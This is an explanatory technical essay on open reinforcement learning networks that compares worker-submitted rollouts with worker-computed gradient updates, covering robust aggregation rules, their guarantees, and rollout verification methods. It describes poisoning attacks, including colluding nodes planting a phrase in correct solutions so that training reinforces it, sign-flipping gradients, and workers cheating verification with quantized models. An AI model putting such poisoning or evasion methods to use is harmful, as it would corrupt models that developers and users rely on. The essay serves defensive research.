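# Robust aggregation in open reinforcement learning: worker rollouts versus worker-computed updates

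## What are the two designs, and whom does each one trust?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training software changes the model so that well-graded behaviour becomes more likely. AI companies usually run this process on clusters they own or rent. An open reinforcement learning network runs it on machines that belong to strangers whom nobody has vetted. These strangers install software, contribute computing time and, on some networks, earn money for it.

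Such a network can take two forms. In the rollout design, the strangers' machines only produce attempts, and a machine that the organisers control trains the model on them. In the update design, the strangers' machines also use their own attempts to compute proposed changes to the model, and the organisers' machine merges the proposals. The choice of design determines what a dishonest participant can send and what anybody else can check about it.

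### The learning rule

The model being trained is called the policy, and it gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the word fragments it writes one after another. A rollout (a "trajectory" in theory papers) is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the last token, together with its reward, a number that grades the result. On mathematics and programming tasks, a short program usually computes the reward. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared final answers with known solutions, ran code against a fixed set of tests, and gave credit for the right format. They placed no constraint on the reasoning before the final answer.

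Write θ for the policy's weights, τ for a rollout, R(τ) for its reward and p(τ | θ) for the probability that the policy produces it. Training tries to raise J(θ), the expected reward. The direction in weight space that raises it fastest is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\cdot\mid\theta)}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p(\tau\mid\theta)\big]$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in a few lines. Expected reward is a sum over all possible rollouts of probability times reward, and only the probability depends on θ. Replacing ∇p with the equal quantity p∇log p turns the derivative back into an average, which sampling can estimate. The logarithm then splits p(τ | θ) into one term per action plus terms for the environment, and the environment's terms drop out because the weights do not affect them. With B sampled rollouts the estimate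 is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}R(\tau_i)\,\nabla\log p(\tau_i\mid\theta)$$

Both designs depend on this sum. Computing each term requires only the weights, the tokens and the reward, so a machine that holds the weights can compute the gradient of a rollout that another machine generated. Different machines can also compute different terms for another machine to add.

Raw rewards make the estimate noisy, and trainers therefore measure each rollout against some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Guo and colleagues used, has the policy answer the same prompt several times (16 in their case) and scores each answer against its own group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

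$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r is the reward and G is the group size. The advantage replaces R(τ) in the estimate, so the update makes every token of a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy, but those safeguards do not matter yet.

Suppose that rewards are 1 or 0 and that one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation 0.242, so the success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If eight of the 16 succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. A lone success therefore gets nearly four times the weight of a success in a group where half succeed, and any rollout's weight depends on the others in its group. Some trainers leave out the division by the standard deviation because it favours questions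 that almost every rollout gets right or almost every rollout gets wrong. Without it, the lone success has an advantage of 0.94, against 0.5 when half the group succeeds. According to the textbook, this weakens the signal from hard questions that the policy rarely solves. With or without the division, a group whose rewards are all equal provides no training signal.

### One round in each design

In the rollout design, each round begins when the trainer, the machine that updates the policy's weights, publishes the current weights. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run on a 32-billion-parameter model in which each broadcast of the weights was 62 GB. A worker, meaning any untrusted contributing machine, downloads the weights, generates rollouts for its assigned prompts and uploads them as files. A validator checks the files and rejects those that fail. The trainer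 then runs the accepted tokens through its own copy of the policy, computes the gradient and takes the optimizer step, which changes the weights. Templar Research's *grail-v0* has the same three roles, though its workers are called miners.

These networks differ in how much they trust what workers report. Jaghouar and colleagues had workers run the programming tests themselves and upload files that included rewards and advantages, which validators compared with preset bounds. A bounds check alone cannot catch a worker that reports a failed attempt as a success, because the reward for success, 1, is within the bounds. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) describes a stricter design, used to train a 9-billion-parameter model on Reliquary, an open network that pays for verified tokens. The protocol uses only the tokens that workers send and ignores any probabilities or hardware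 details they report, and the trusted side does the scoring.

The update design grew out of federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, give the example of hospitals that want a better treatment policy than any could learn alone but may not share patient records. A server broadcasts the weights to K workers. Each worker collects a batch of rollouts in its own copy of the environment, scores them and averages their gradients. It keeps the rollouts and returns only the average, a vector with one entry for every weight in the policy. In a variant, workers train for many steps and return a pseudo-gradient, the difference between their weights before and after training. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports on a 72-billion-parameter language model trained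 this way by about 20 participants.

| Step | Rollout design | Update design |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to workers | Weights and assigned prompts | Weights |
| Generating rollouts | Worker | Worker |
| Reward and advantage | Trainer's side; on some networks the worker | Worker |
| Gradient | Trainer | Worker |
| Sent back | Tokens, sometimes with rewards and proofs | One vector per worker |
| Combining | Average over accepted rollouts | Robust rule over K vectors |
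| Optimizer step | Trainer | Server |

In symbols, with η for the step size and S for the set of rollouts that passed the checks, the trainer in the rollout design computes

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}A_i\,\nabla\log p(\tau_i\mid\theta)$$

and the server in the update design computes

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,F(g_1,\dots,g_K)$$

where g₁ to g_K are the workers' vectors and F is the rule that combines them. If every worker is honest, all send equally many rollouts, each comparison group stays with one worker and F is the plain average, the two formulas give the same new weights. They part ways only when somebody cheats.

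A plain average fails in that case. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single dishonest worker can make the average equal any vector U by sending KU minus the sum of everyone else's vectors. The same holds for any fixed weighting of the vectors. F therefore has to be a robust rule, such as a median, that a dishonest minority can shift only by a bounded amount. The tightness of that bound depends on the honest spread σ, which is how far honest workers' vectors differ from one another, because F cannot reliably distinguish a false vector within that spread from an honest one.

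The rollout design also uses an average, but the same trick does not work there. A worker submits tokens and cannot submit U itself, because the trainer computes the gradient from those tokens with its own weights. This limits what a worker can contribute to the average, though the size of that limit has to be calculated.

Blanchard and colleagues considered both ways of dividing the work in supervised learning and found a problem with each. If the machines agree on data, each must repeat the heavy computation that distribution was supposed to spread. If they agree on an update, nobody can tell whether the sender computed it correctly from real data. In supervised learning, the data already exist and most of the computation goes into the gradient. In reinforcement learning on language models, generating the data takes more computation than training on it. In the run that Jaghouar and colleagues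 describe, generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much. Having workers generate the rollouts and a central trainer compute the gradient therefore still distributes most of the computation, which removes much of the objection to sharing data.

### The threat model

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers a faulty graphics card as well as a deliberate attacker. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers know the combining rule, see the honest workers' vectors before choosing their own, and coordinate with each other. Fan and colleagues add that a worker may behave well in one round and badly in the next, and that the server keeps no history that could identify it.

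The usual assumption is that dishonest workers are a minority. Fan and colleagues require α, the fraction of workers that are dishonest (Byzantine), to be below one half. Any rule that treats all workers alike needs some limit of this kind, because dishonest workers who send half or more of the vectors could imitate the honest workers completely.

This condition is hard to meet on an open network because false identities are easy to create. A hospital consortium knows how many hospitals it has, but on the network that Jaghouar and colleagues built, a worker is a cryptographic address plus a machine that reports its own hardware, and one person can own many addresses. Fanucci and El Hassani count the 161 accounts that contributed to their run, not the people behind them. An operator with a small share of the hardware could use a few hundred addresses to get a majority of the votes.

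False identities hurt the two designs differently. A robust aggregation rule relies on an honest majority, so its guarantee fails once false identities make up half of the workers. A check on a single rollout gives the same result however many accounts its sender controls, and every accepted rollout takes computation to produce, or at least to fake well. Extra accounts still help a cheat in the rollout design, for example by letting it return after being expelled. Jaghouar and colleagues evict a worker whose file fails the checks and take a financial penalty from its deposit, so returning under a new identity costs another deposit.

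Both designs assume the centre is honest. The rollout design needs an honest trainer, honest validators and, where it uses rewards, an honest scoring program. The update design needs an honest server, which Blanchard and colleagues point out could be spread over several machines using standard replication techniques.

Attackers can have different aims, and a defence against one may do nothing against another. The theory of robust rules concentrates on sabotage. Fan and colleagues describe the Byzantine worker's goal as "breaking or at least slowing down the convergence", so their guarantee concerns how many rollouts the system needs before the policy gradient becomes small.

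*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a subtler aim, in which colluding nodes try to plant a behaviour in the policy while keeping its reward high. In the simplest case, the attacker adds the phrase "All hail to the thief" to the start of the reasoning in a correct maths solution. The solution still earns full reward because its answer and format are correct. GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token in the rollout, so the phrase becomes more likely along with the correct solution. A convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because if the phrase doesn't affect the reward, the gradient can shrink to zero while the policy still produces the phrase.

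Other workers have no interest in changing the policy and only want to be paid for less work. Jaghouar and colleagues guard against workers who generate with a smaller model, cut rollouts short, or choose easy or already completed problems. Fanucci and El Hassani found that a worker who compresses the policy's weights to four bits on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, would earn 59% more paid tokens per second if the network had no minimum standard of agreement with the trainer's model. Such a worker unintentionally harms the policy, since rollouts from a different model pull it towards that model. In the update design, the equivalent fraud would be to submit a stale or copied vector as fresh work.

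### The version without a trainer

Some networks have no central machine. In this peer-to-peer variant, each node keeps its own policy, publishes its rollouts as plain text, and trains on a mixture of its own and other nodes' rollouts, which it scores locally. Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025) tested this with eight small language models in *Sharing is Caring*. Nodes that drew half of their training rollouts from other nodes earned 94% more total reward than nodes that trained alone. Part of that gain may come from selection, because the sharing nodes could discard rollouts with zero advantage and the solitary ones could not. Nodes that drew three quarters of their rollouts from others did worse than those that drew half, and their progress swung up and down.

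The variant belongs with the rollout design because nodes exchange text and each computes its own gradient. Nodes don't need to trust a trainer, but each must validate the rollouts it receives. This is hard when the nodes run different models. A provenance check tests whether a rollout came from the assigned model and prompt, so it cannot be applied if there is no assigned model. Blagoev and colleagues observe that an improbable completion in such a network need not be malicious.

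Anyone choosing between the designs still faces two open questions. The first is how far a dishonest worker with a given share of the network can move the policy by sending tokens, compared with sending vectors. The second is which guarantees carry over from vectors to rollouts. The theorems about robust rules assume that most workers are honest and that the honest workers' vectors scatter around one true gradient. A trainer that holds rollouts could compute a gradient for each and apply the same rule to those gradients. But the rollouts come from different prompts, and their advantages depend on neighbouring rollouts, so the gradients may not scatter in the way the proofs require.

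## How does a robust rule combine workers' updates, and what does it guarantee?

The arithmetic of a robust rule is easiest to follow for a policy with a single weight, where each worker's vector is one number. Suppose seven honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and three Byzantine workers each send −10. The honest numbers average 1.01, but all ten average −2.29. A server that took the plain mean would therefore move the weight in the wrong direction, by more than twice the correct distance.

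### Four robust rules

The median is the middle value once the numbers are in order. With ten numbers, it is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth, here 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. The result would be the same even if the attackers sent minus ten million. For a real policy, the server takes the median of each weight separately (the coordinate-wise median).

The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, where f is the number of Byzantine workers the rule is meant to tolerate. With f = 3, removing all three false values also removes three honest ones, and the remaining values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 average 0.925.

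*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed gradient descent with both rules. If each of K workers averages B samples, the trimmed mean's error is of order α/√B + 1/√(KB), up to logarithmic factors. The median adds a term of order 1/B but needs weaker assumptions. Adding workers reduces the 1/√(KB) term, which is ordinary sampling noise, but the α/√B term falls only if each worker uses more samples.

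Krum returns the submitted vector with the smallest total squared distance to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours, so remote vectors have no influence on a vector's score. Blanchard and colleagues show that if the total included the distances to all the other vectors, two colluding workers could defeat the rule. One would send a huge vector, which drags the average of all the vectors far away, and the other would send exactly that average, which is the point with the smallest total. The proof for Krum requires K > 2f + 2, or at least nine workers if three are Byzantine. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a slight variant that counts the K − f nearest vectors, including the vector itself. On the ten numbers above, this variant gives 1.0 a score of 0.11 and −10 a score of 477, and returns 1.0.

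The geometric median is the point with the smallest total unsquared distance to all the vectors. For single numbers it is the ordinary median. For longer vectors it treats each vector as a whole instead of taking a separate median for each weight. *MMPG*, by Cao and Lai, applies it to policy gradients. It relies on a lemma that if a fraction 1 − β of the vectors lie within distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within 2(1 − β)/(1 − 2β) times r of that point. With three dishonest workers in ten the factor is 3.5, and at 45% it is 11. In the paper's test, two of five agents sent reversed or random gradients. Ordinary policy gradient failed, and the version with the geometric median earned more reward.

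### What counts as robust

Allouah and colleagues give a definition that covers all four rules. Write ḡ for the mean of the honest vectors. A rule F is robust with coefficient κ if

$$\|F(g_1,\dots,g_K)-\bar g\|^2\le\kappa\,\sigma^2,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{K-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|g_i-\bar g\|^2$$

for every possible set of vectors and whichever K − f of them are honest. The error may grow with the honest spread σ but not with anything the attackers send. In the example σ² is 0.0155. The median misses ḡ by 0.064, a squared error of 0.27σ². The plain mean misses by 3.3, a squared error of about 700σ², and the attackers could make this as large as they like, so the plain mean has no κ.

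No rule can have a κ below α/(1 − 2α). Suppose that seven of the ten workers send 0 and three send 1. If the seven are the honest ones, σ is zero and the rule has to return exactly 0. But the honest workers might instead be the three who sent 1 and four of those who sent 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so the rule has to return 0 again. In the second case ḡ is 0.43 and σ² is 0.245, so the squared error is 0.75σ², and 0.75 is the value of α/(1 − 2α) when α is 0.3.

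| Rule | Result in the example | Proved value of κ | κ at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.925 | 6α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)² | 7.9 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 6(1 − α)/(1 − 2α) | 10.5 |
| Median | 0.95 | 4(1 − α)²/(1 − 2α)² | 12.25 |
| Geometric median | 0.95 | 4(1 − α)²/(1 − 2α)² | 12.25 |
| Lower limit for any rule | | α/(1 − 2α) | 0.75 |

These values are upper bounds on squared error, so 12.25 means that the median is off by at most 3.5σ. All of them grow without limit as α approaches one half. As α approaches zero, the trimmed mean's κ also approaches zero, but the other rules' κ does not. This reflects a real weakness in those rules, not just loose proofs. If half the honest workers send −1 and half send 1, a single dishonest 1 moves the median from 0 to 1, an error of one σ, however many workers there are.

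Allouah and colleagues fix this with nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each vector with the average of its K − f nearest vectors, itself included. In the example, the seven nearest to any honest number are the seven honest numbers, so each of these becomes their mean, 1.01. Each −10 becomes −3.76. The median of the new list is therefore the honest mean. With this step, all four rules have a κ of order α, but the server must compute the distance between every pair of vectors.

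Researchers are still revising the published constants. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule. For ten workers, three of them Byzantine, their formulas put Krum's κ* between 1.3 and 10.2. They also give the first proof that Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring vectors, is robust. If it averages the best seven, its κ* lies between 3 and 7.8. Practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, but the two ranges overlap, so these bounds do not yet show which rule has the smaller κ*.

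None of these formulas contains d, the number of weights in the policy, partly because σ² adds up the variance of every weight and so tends to grow with d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) instead measures the spread by the variance in the single noisiest direction. With σ² defined this way, coordinate-wise rules can err by σ√(αd), while the best known rules err by σ√α. For a policy with 32 billion weights, √d is about 179,000.

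### FedPG-BR, step by step

A robust rule limits the error of one round, but training takes many rounds, and each round's rollouts come from the policy that the previous rounds produced. Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR (Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience) for this setting. It was the first federated reinforcement learning algorithm proven to converge despite Byzantine workers.

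Their σ is stricter than the one above. They assume that for every policy, the gradient computed from any single rollout lies within σ of the true gradient. An honest worker's average over B rollouts then lies within σ too, and two honest vectors are never more than 2σ apart. Usually they are much closer, because averaging cancels noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, all honest vectors lie within σ√(V/B) of the true gradient, where V = 2 log(2K/δ). The server therefore tries a tight filter and keeps a wide one in reserve:

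1. Set the radius r to 2σ√(V/B). For each vector, count how many of the K vectors lie within r of it, and call the vector a candidate if the count exceeds K/2.
2. Average the candidates. The candidate closest to this average becomes the central vector.
3. Keep every vector within r of the central vector.
4. If fewer than (1 − α)K vectors remain, the filter must have dropped honest ones. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with r = 2σ.
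5. Average whatever remains. Call the result μ.

Step 1 works because the dishonest workers are a minority. A vector with more than K/2 vectors nearby has at least one honest vector nearby, so under the wide filter every candidate lies within 2σ + σ = 3σ of the true gradient. Fan and colleagues then argue that the central vector lies within σ of the true gradient. If so, the wide filter keeps every honest vector, and any dishonest vector it keeps lies within 3σ of the true gradient. The corresponding limit for the tight filter is 3σ√(V/B).

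The argument that the central vector lies within σ of the true gradient has a gap, though. The proof shows that the candidates' average lies within 2σ of the true gradient, but the candidate nearest that average can still be more than σ from the gradient. For example, the assumption permits all seven honest workers to send 1 when the true gradient is 0 and σ = 1. If the attackers send 1.25, 3 and 3.25, the candidates are the seven honest numbers plus 1.25 and 3. Their average is 1.25, so an attacker's number becomes the centre, and the filter keeps everything within 2 of it, including 3.25. In general, the filter can accept vectors up to 5σ from the true gradient, and a centre 3σ away can also exclude an honest vector on the other side. An earlier filter by Khanduri and colleagues, which Fan and colleagues adapted, allows for a centre up to 3σ away, so it needs a radius of 4σ and accepts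 vectors up to 7σ away. The same allowance would probably repair FedPG-BR, but with larger constants.

After filtering, the server doesn't take just one step along μ. It takes a random number of steps, B/b on average, and before each one it collects b rollouts of its own with the current weights θₙ. It then moves along

$$v_n=\mu+\frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big[g(\tau_j\mid\theta_n)-\omega_j\,g(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)\Big],\qquad \omega_j=\frac{p(\tau_j\mid\theta_0)}{p(\tau_j\mid\theta_n)}$$

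Here g is the gradient from one rollout and θ₀ is the set of weights that the workers used. The bracket estimates how much the true gradient has changed since the server updated the weights from θ₀, and the ratio ω corrects for the rollouts coming from the newer policy. This lets the server use the workers' gradient for several steps. The bracket is zero on the first step and does not correct μ on later ones, so any error in μ enters every step in full. The server's trusted rollouts reduce the sampling needed but do not protect against a dishonest worker's vector that got through the filter.

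### The convergence theorem

After T rounds, Fan and colleagues pick one of the T policies at random and bound its expected squared gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\tilde\theta)\|^2\le\frac{2\Psi\Delta}{T\sqrt[3]{B}}+\frac{8s}{K}+96\,\alpha^2Vs,\qquad s=\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2B}$$

A corrected proof in the paper's appendix multiplies the whole bound by four, which changes none of what follows about how the terms scale.

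The T term measures unfinished training and vanishes as training goes on. In it, Δ is the gap between the best possible reward and the initial reward, and Ψ is a constant for how sharply the gradient can change. The K term is the sampling noise of the honest workers, who together contribute about KB rollouts a round. The α² term is the damage that dishonest workers can do, and it is zero if there are none. Otherwise it remains however long training runs, and adding workers does not reduce it if the dishonest share stays the same. Only a larger batch per worker shrinks it, roughly in proportion to 1/B. The theorem requires δ to be at most 1/(5KB), so V grows with the logarithm of B, and halving the α² term requires slightly more than doubling the batch.

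With ten workers, α = 0.3 and B = 48, the sampling term is 0.03σ² and the dishonest term is 7.9σ², over 200 times as large. Reducing the dishonest term to 0.1σ² would take about 5,500 rollouts per worker per round.

Fan and colleagues also convert the theorem into the number of rollouts each worker needs to bring the squared gradient below ε:

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{5/3}K^{2/3}}+\frac{\alpha^{4/3}}{\varepsilon^{5/3}}\right)$$

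Each new participant reduces everyone's workload when all workers are honest. If a fraction α of them are dishonest, the workload per worker can't fall below a minimum that doesn't depend on K, the number of workers. Ignoring constants, this minimum becomes the main limit on savings once α exceeds 1/√K, which is 32% for ten workers and 10% for a hundred.

### How FedPG-BR did in tests

The experiments used ten workers, three of them Byzantine, on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and making a simulated two-legged animal run (HalfCheetah). Fan and colleagues repeated each run with ten random seeds and compared FedPG-BR with two algorithms that average the workers' gradients without a filter, and with an honest agent training alone.

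In the random-noise test, the Byzantine workers sent random vectors. In the random-action test, they ignored the policy and acted at random, then computed gradients from the resulting rollouts. In the sign-flipping test, they multiplied the correct gradient by −2.5. If three of ten workers do this, the plain average is (7 − 7.5)/10 = −0.05 times the true gradient, which is close to zero and points in the opposite direction.

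On HalfCheetah, all three attacks made the unfiltered algorithms perform worse than one agent working alone, and the random-action attack stopped them from learning at all. FedPG-BR with three attackers did about as well as with ten honest workers. Results were similar on the other two tasks.

A harder test used attackers that knew how the filter works. They pooled their own correctly computed gradients to estimate the true gradient, and estimated σ as half the largest distance between any two of those gradients. They then all sent the pooled gradient shifted by three times the estimated σ. FedPG-BR did slightly worse than with ten honest workers but much better than a single agent. This is decent evidence that the filter limits the damage, but the attackers did not aim the shift against the gradient, and an attack that stays within the spread of honest gradients can be more harmful than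 one at the edge of what the filter accepts.

The experiments also used δ = 0.6, whereas the theorem would require about 0.0004 for HalfCheetah. The larger δ reduces the tight filter's radius from 1.34σ to about 0.76σ, so the tests ran a stricter filter than the proof covers. The server also needs a value for σ, which Fan and colleagues set separately for each task, from 0.06 to 0.9. The largest policy had about 6,000 weights.

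Some of the attacks may be weak tests. In *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024) found that random actions by three of 13 agents barely affected plain averaging on CartPole, although random actions had stopped the unfiltered algorithms on the same task in the earlier study. The attack broke plain averaging on LunarLander. The outcome evidently depends on the task and the learning algorithm as well as the rule.

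### Weaker assumptions and stronger conclusions

Fan and colleagues' limit on every single rollout is hard to defend, since one freak rollout violates it. Jordan and colleagues replace it in their algorithm ByzPG with a limit on the variance, so that the squared distance from the true gradient only has to be at most σ² on average. Each round of ByzPG begins with a random draw. With probability p, every worker samples a large batch of B rollouts and the server combines their gradients with a robust rule. Otherwise the server samples a small batch by itself and uses it to update the previous estimate. The guarantee is

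$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\tilde\theta)\|^2\le\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi_0]}{\eta T}+\frac{C\sigma^2}{B}\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

where Φ₀ measures how far the start is from the optimum, η is the step size and C is a constant. The dishonest term again survives any amount of training and falls as 1/B. It is now proportional to α instead of α², which is the usual price in robust statistics for allowing occasional extreme values.

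ByzPG also needs fewer rollouts per worker, and with a fixed dishonest share the number still falls as 1/√K. The reason is less helpful to an open network than it sounds. Jordan and colleagues set p to 1/B, so a worker averages one rollout per round, while the server samples its small batch in almost every round. The trusted machine generates at least about as many rollouts as any worker does. (Their main result goes on to remove the server altogether.)

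Both theorems promise only a stationary point, a policy at which the gradient is small. That need not be a good policy. If a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy that never succeeds gets no reward from any rollout, and its estimated gradient is exactly zero. Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, bound the distance to the best achievable reward J* instead:

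$$J^*-J(\theta_T)\le\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{KT}}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log K+\log T}{T}}\right)$$

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and ε_bias measures how much the policy's form restricts what it can learn. The guarantee depends on the robust rule through λ, the rule's worst error divided by the largest distance between two honest vectors.

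In this bound, the term due to dishonest workers does fall with T, although each worker samples only two rollouts per round. Each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients from all rounds so far, corrected for the changes in the policy, and the spread of these averages shrinks roughly as 1/√T. This averaging replaces the large batches that FedPG-BR uses. The server also scales every step to a preset length, so a dishonest worker can change the step's direction but not its length.

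With the best rules, λ is proportional to f/K and, as before, doubling the number of workers halves each one's workload only while f stays below about √K. Ganesh and colleagues list three rules as achieving this λ. One of them, minimum diameter averaging, examines every possible group of K − f vectors and averages the tightest group. There are 120 groups with three Byzantine workers in ten, and about 3 × 10²⁵ with 30 in a hundred. The trimmed mean, also on the list, takes little compute, but its λ has an extra factor of min(√d, 2√(K − f)), so it achieves proportionality to f/K only for policies with few weights relative to the number of workers.

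Guaranteeing a global optimum requires an assumption that Fan and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues do not need. Moving the policy's weights in any direction must change its action probabilities by at least some minimum amount (formally, the Fisher information matrix must have no eigenvalue near zero). Ganesh and colleagues point to simple policies that satisfy this assumption, such as bell-shaped action distributions whose mean is a linear function of the state. Large neural networks generally don't satisfy it. In a language model with separate output weights, for instance, adding the same vector to every token's weights raises all the scores equally and leaves every probability unchanged. For such models, the theorem does not guarantee a global optimum.

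Ganesh and colleagues tested six rules against random noise, random actions and sign flipping, again with three adversaries among ten workers. On CartPole, all six reached the maximum score within 1,000 rollouts. On a harder balancing task, only minimum diameter averaging reached the top score under every attack. Random actions gave the rules more trouble than random noise and sign flipping, which alter the vectors directly. A worker that computes its gradient correctly from bad rollouts may send a vector that looks ordinary, and a rule that receives only vectors has no other information for detecting the attack.

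### What the guarantees assume

The convergence theorems of Fan, Jordan and Ganesh and their colleagues share these conditions:

- **An honest majority in every round.** In the first two analyses, different workers may be Byzantine in different rounds. The server generally also needs an upper limit on their number, because the filter in FedPG-BR, the trimmed mean and Krum all use it as an input.
- **One common task.** All honest workers face identical copies of the same environment, so their vectors estimate the same gradient.
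- **Independent sampling with the current weights.** Honest workers draw their rollouts separately, from the policy that the server has just sent, and report in the same round.
- **Limited noise.** Ganesh and colleagues, like Jordan and colleagues, limit the variance. Fan and colleagues limit every single rollout, and so does newer work such as *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026).
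- **A smooth policy and bounded rewards.** A small change in the weights may change the logarithm of an action's probability only by a limited amount, and the slope itself may not change abruptly.
- **An honest server.** In FedPG-BR and ByzPG it also needs its own copy of the environment to sample from. Ganesh and colleagues avoid this, and with it a further assumption about the variance of the ratio ω, which they consider impossible to verify in practice.

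Of these conditions, the common task is the one whose absence has the best-understood effect. Allouah and colleagues consider honest workers whose true gradients differ, with a mean squared distance of up to G² from their average. No algorithm can then guarantee a squared gradient below the order of αG², however long it trains and however many samples each worker takes. A larger batch reduces noise but not the real differences between the workers' tasks, which can hide dishonest vectors as easily as noise can.

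## How does a trainer check rollouts from workers it does not trust?

A trainer that receives rollouts can test them against its own calculations, because it has the weights that should have produced them, the prompts it assigned and the program that grades the answers. A server that combines worker-computed updates has only the workers' vectors.

A provenance check tests the rollout's origin. The validator runs the assigned model on the assigned prompt and checks whether the rollout is consistent with them. Reward recomputation checks the grade by scoring the answer again on a trusted machine. An outlier filter instead compares a rollout with other workers' rollouts and discards whatever looks unusual.

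Outlier filters are the checks most similar to robust rules, and they need an honest majority for the same reason. They also work poorly for language models. If only one rollout in a group of 16 solves a problem, it is an outlier with an advantage of 3.9, and a filter that removed it would discard the rollout most useful for training. Provenance checks and reward recomputation give the same result however many other workers cheat, and working networks rely mainly on them. Some of these checks use statistical tests, but they compare a rollout with the model rather than with other workers' rollouts.

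INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 checked much the same things, with one large exception in the fifth row:

| What the validator tests | INTELLECT-2 | grail-v0 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned model | Fingerprint of hidden states every 32 tokens | Fingerprint at 16 positions, plus reported token probabilities |
| Assigned prompt | Repeats the draw from a known seed | Compares with the miner's assigned prompt |
| Tokens sampled from that model | Shape of the token probabilities | 10th percentile and median of the token probabilities |
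| Natural ending | Maximum length, or an end token with probability above 0.1 | Maximum length, or an end token with a plausible probability |
| Reward | Within preset bounds | Recomputed |
| Timing | Before training, on a random subset | During training, on a sample |
| Penalty | Loss of deposit and eviction | Ban of about two hours |

### Rebuilding hidden states in one pass

A trainer can't reliably check which model produced a rollout by running the model again and comparing the text, because graphics cards add numbers in varying orders and so round differently each time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same software, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different outputs.

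*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compares hidden states instead of text. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes at each token and then converts into probabilities for the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, the list has 4,096 entries. Once every 32 tokens, the worker keeps only the 128 largest entries, because rounding mostly disturbs small numbers. Across 2,000 queries, 99.5% of the top 128 entries kept the same exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) when the validator recomputed them, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 entries.

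TOPLOC uses modular arithmetic to fit a polynomial through 128 points, each a position and its value. It stores the polynomial's coefficients, which take 256 bytes, and the modulus, which takes 2. Storing the positions and values directly would take 768 bytes.

The validator then feeds the prompt and completion into its own copy of the model. Generating text takes one pass per token because each token depends on the ones before it, but a single pass computes every hidden state once all the tokens are known. The validator finds its own 128 largest entries, evaluates the worker's polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own values. It rejects the rollout if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the finer digits differ by too much on average.

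In the tests, honest workers with different graphics cards and attention software never had more than 28 mismatches. Generating with a different model caused at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to the prompt caused at least 67, even when the instruction was only to praise tacos. A threshold of 38 mismatches separates the honest workers from the other two cases.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a change of model. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to detect quantization, the compression of a model to fewer bits. Jaghouar and colleagues describe TOPLOC as reliable against quantized models, but those tests do not support that claim. This matters in reinforcement learning because consecutive policies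 differ only slightly, so a worker that keeps using old weights might pass the check.

### INTELLECT-2: careful about tokens, trusting about rewards

In INTELLECT-2, computing the fingerprints slowed the workers by about 1%. Each worker also compared a checksum of its downloaded weights with the trainer's, because it could have lost its deposit by unknowingly generating rollouts with a corrupted copy.

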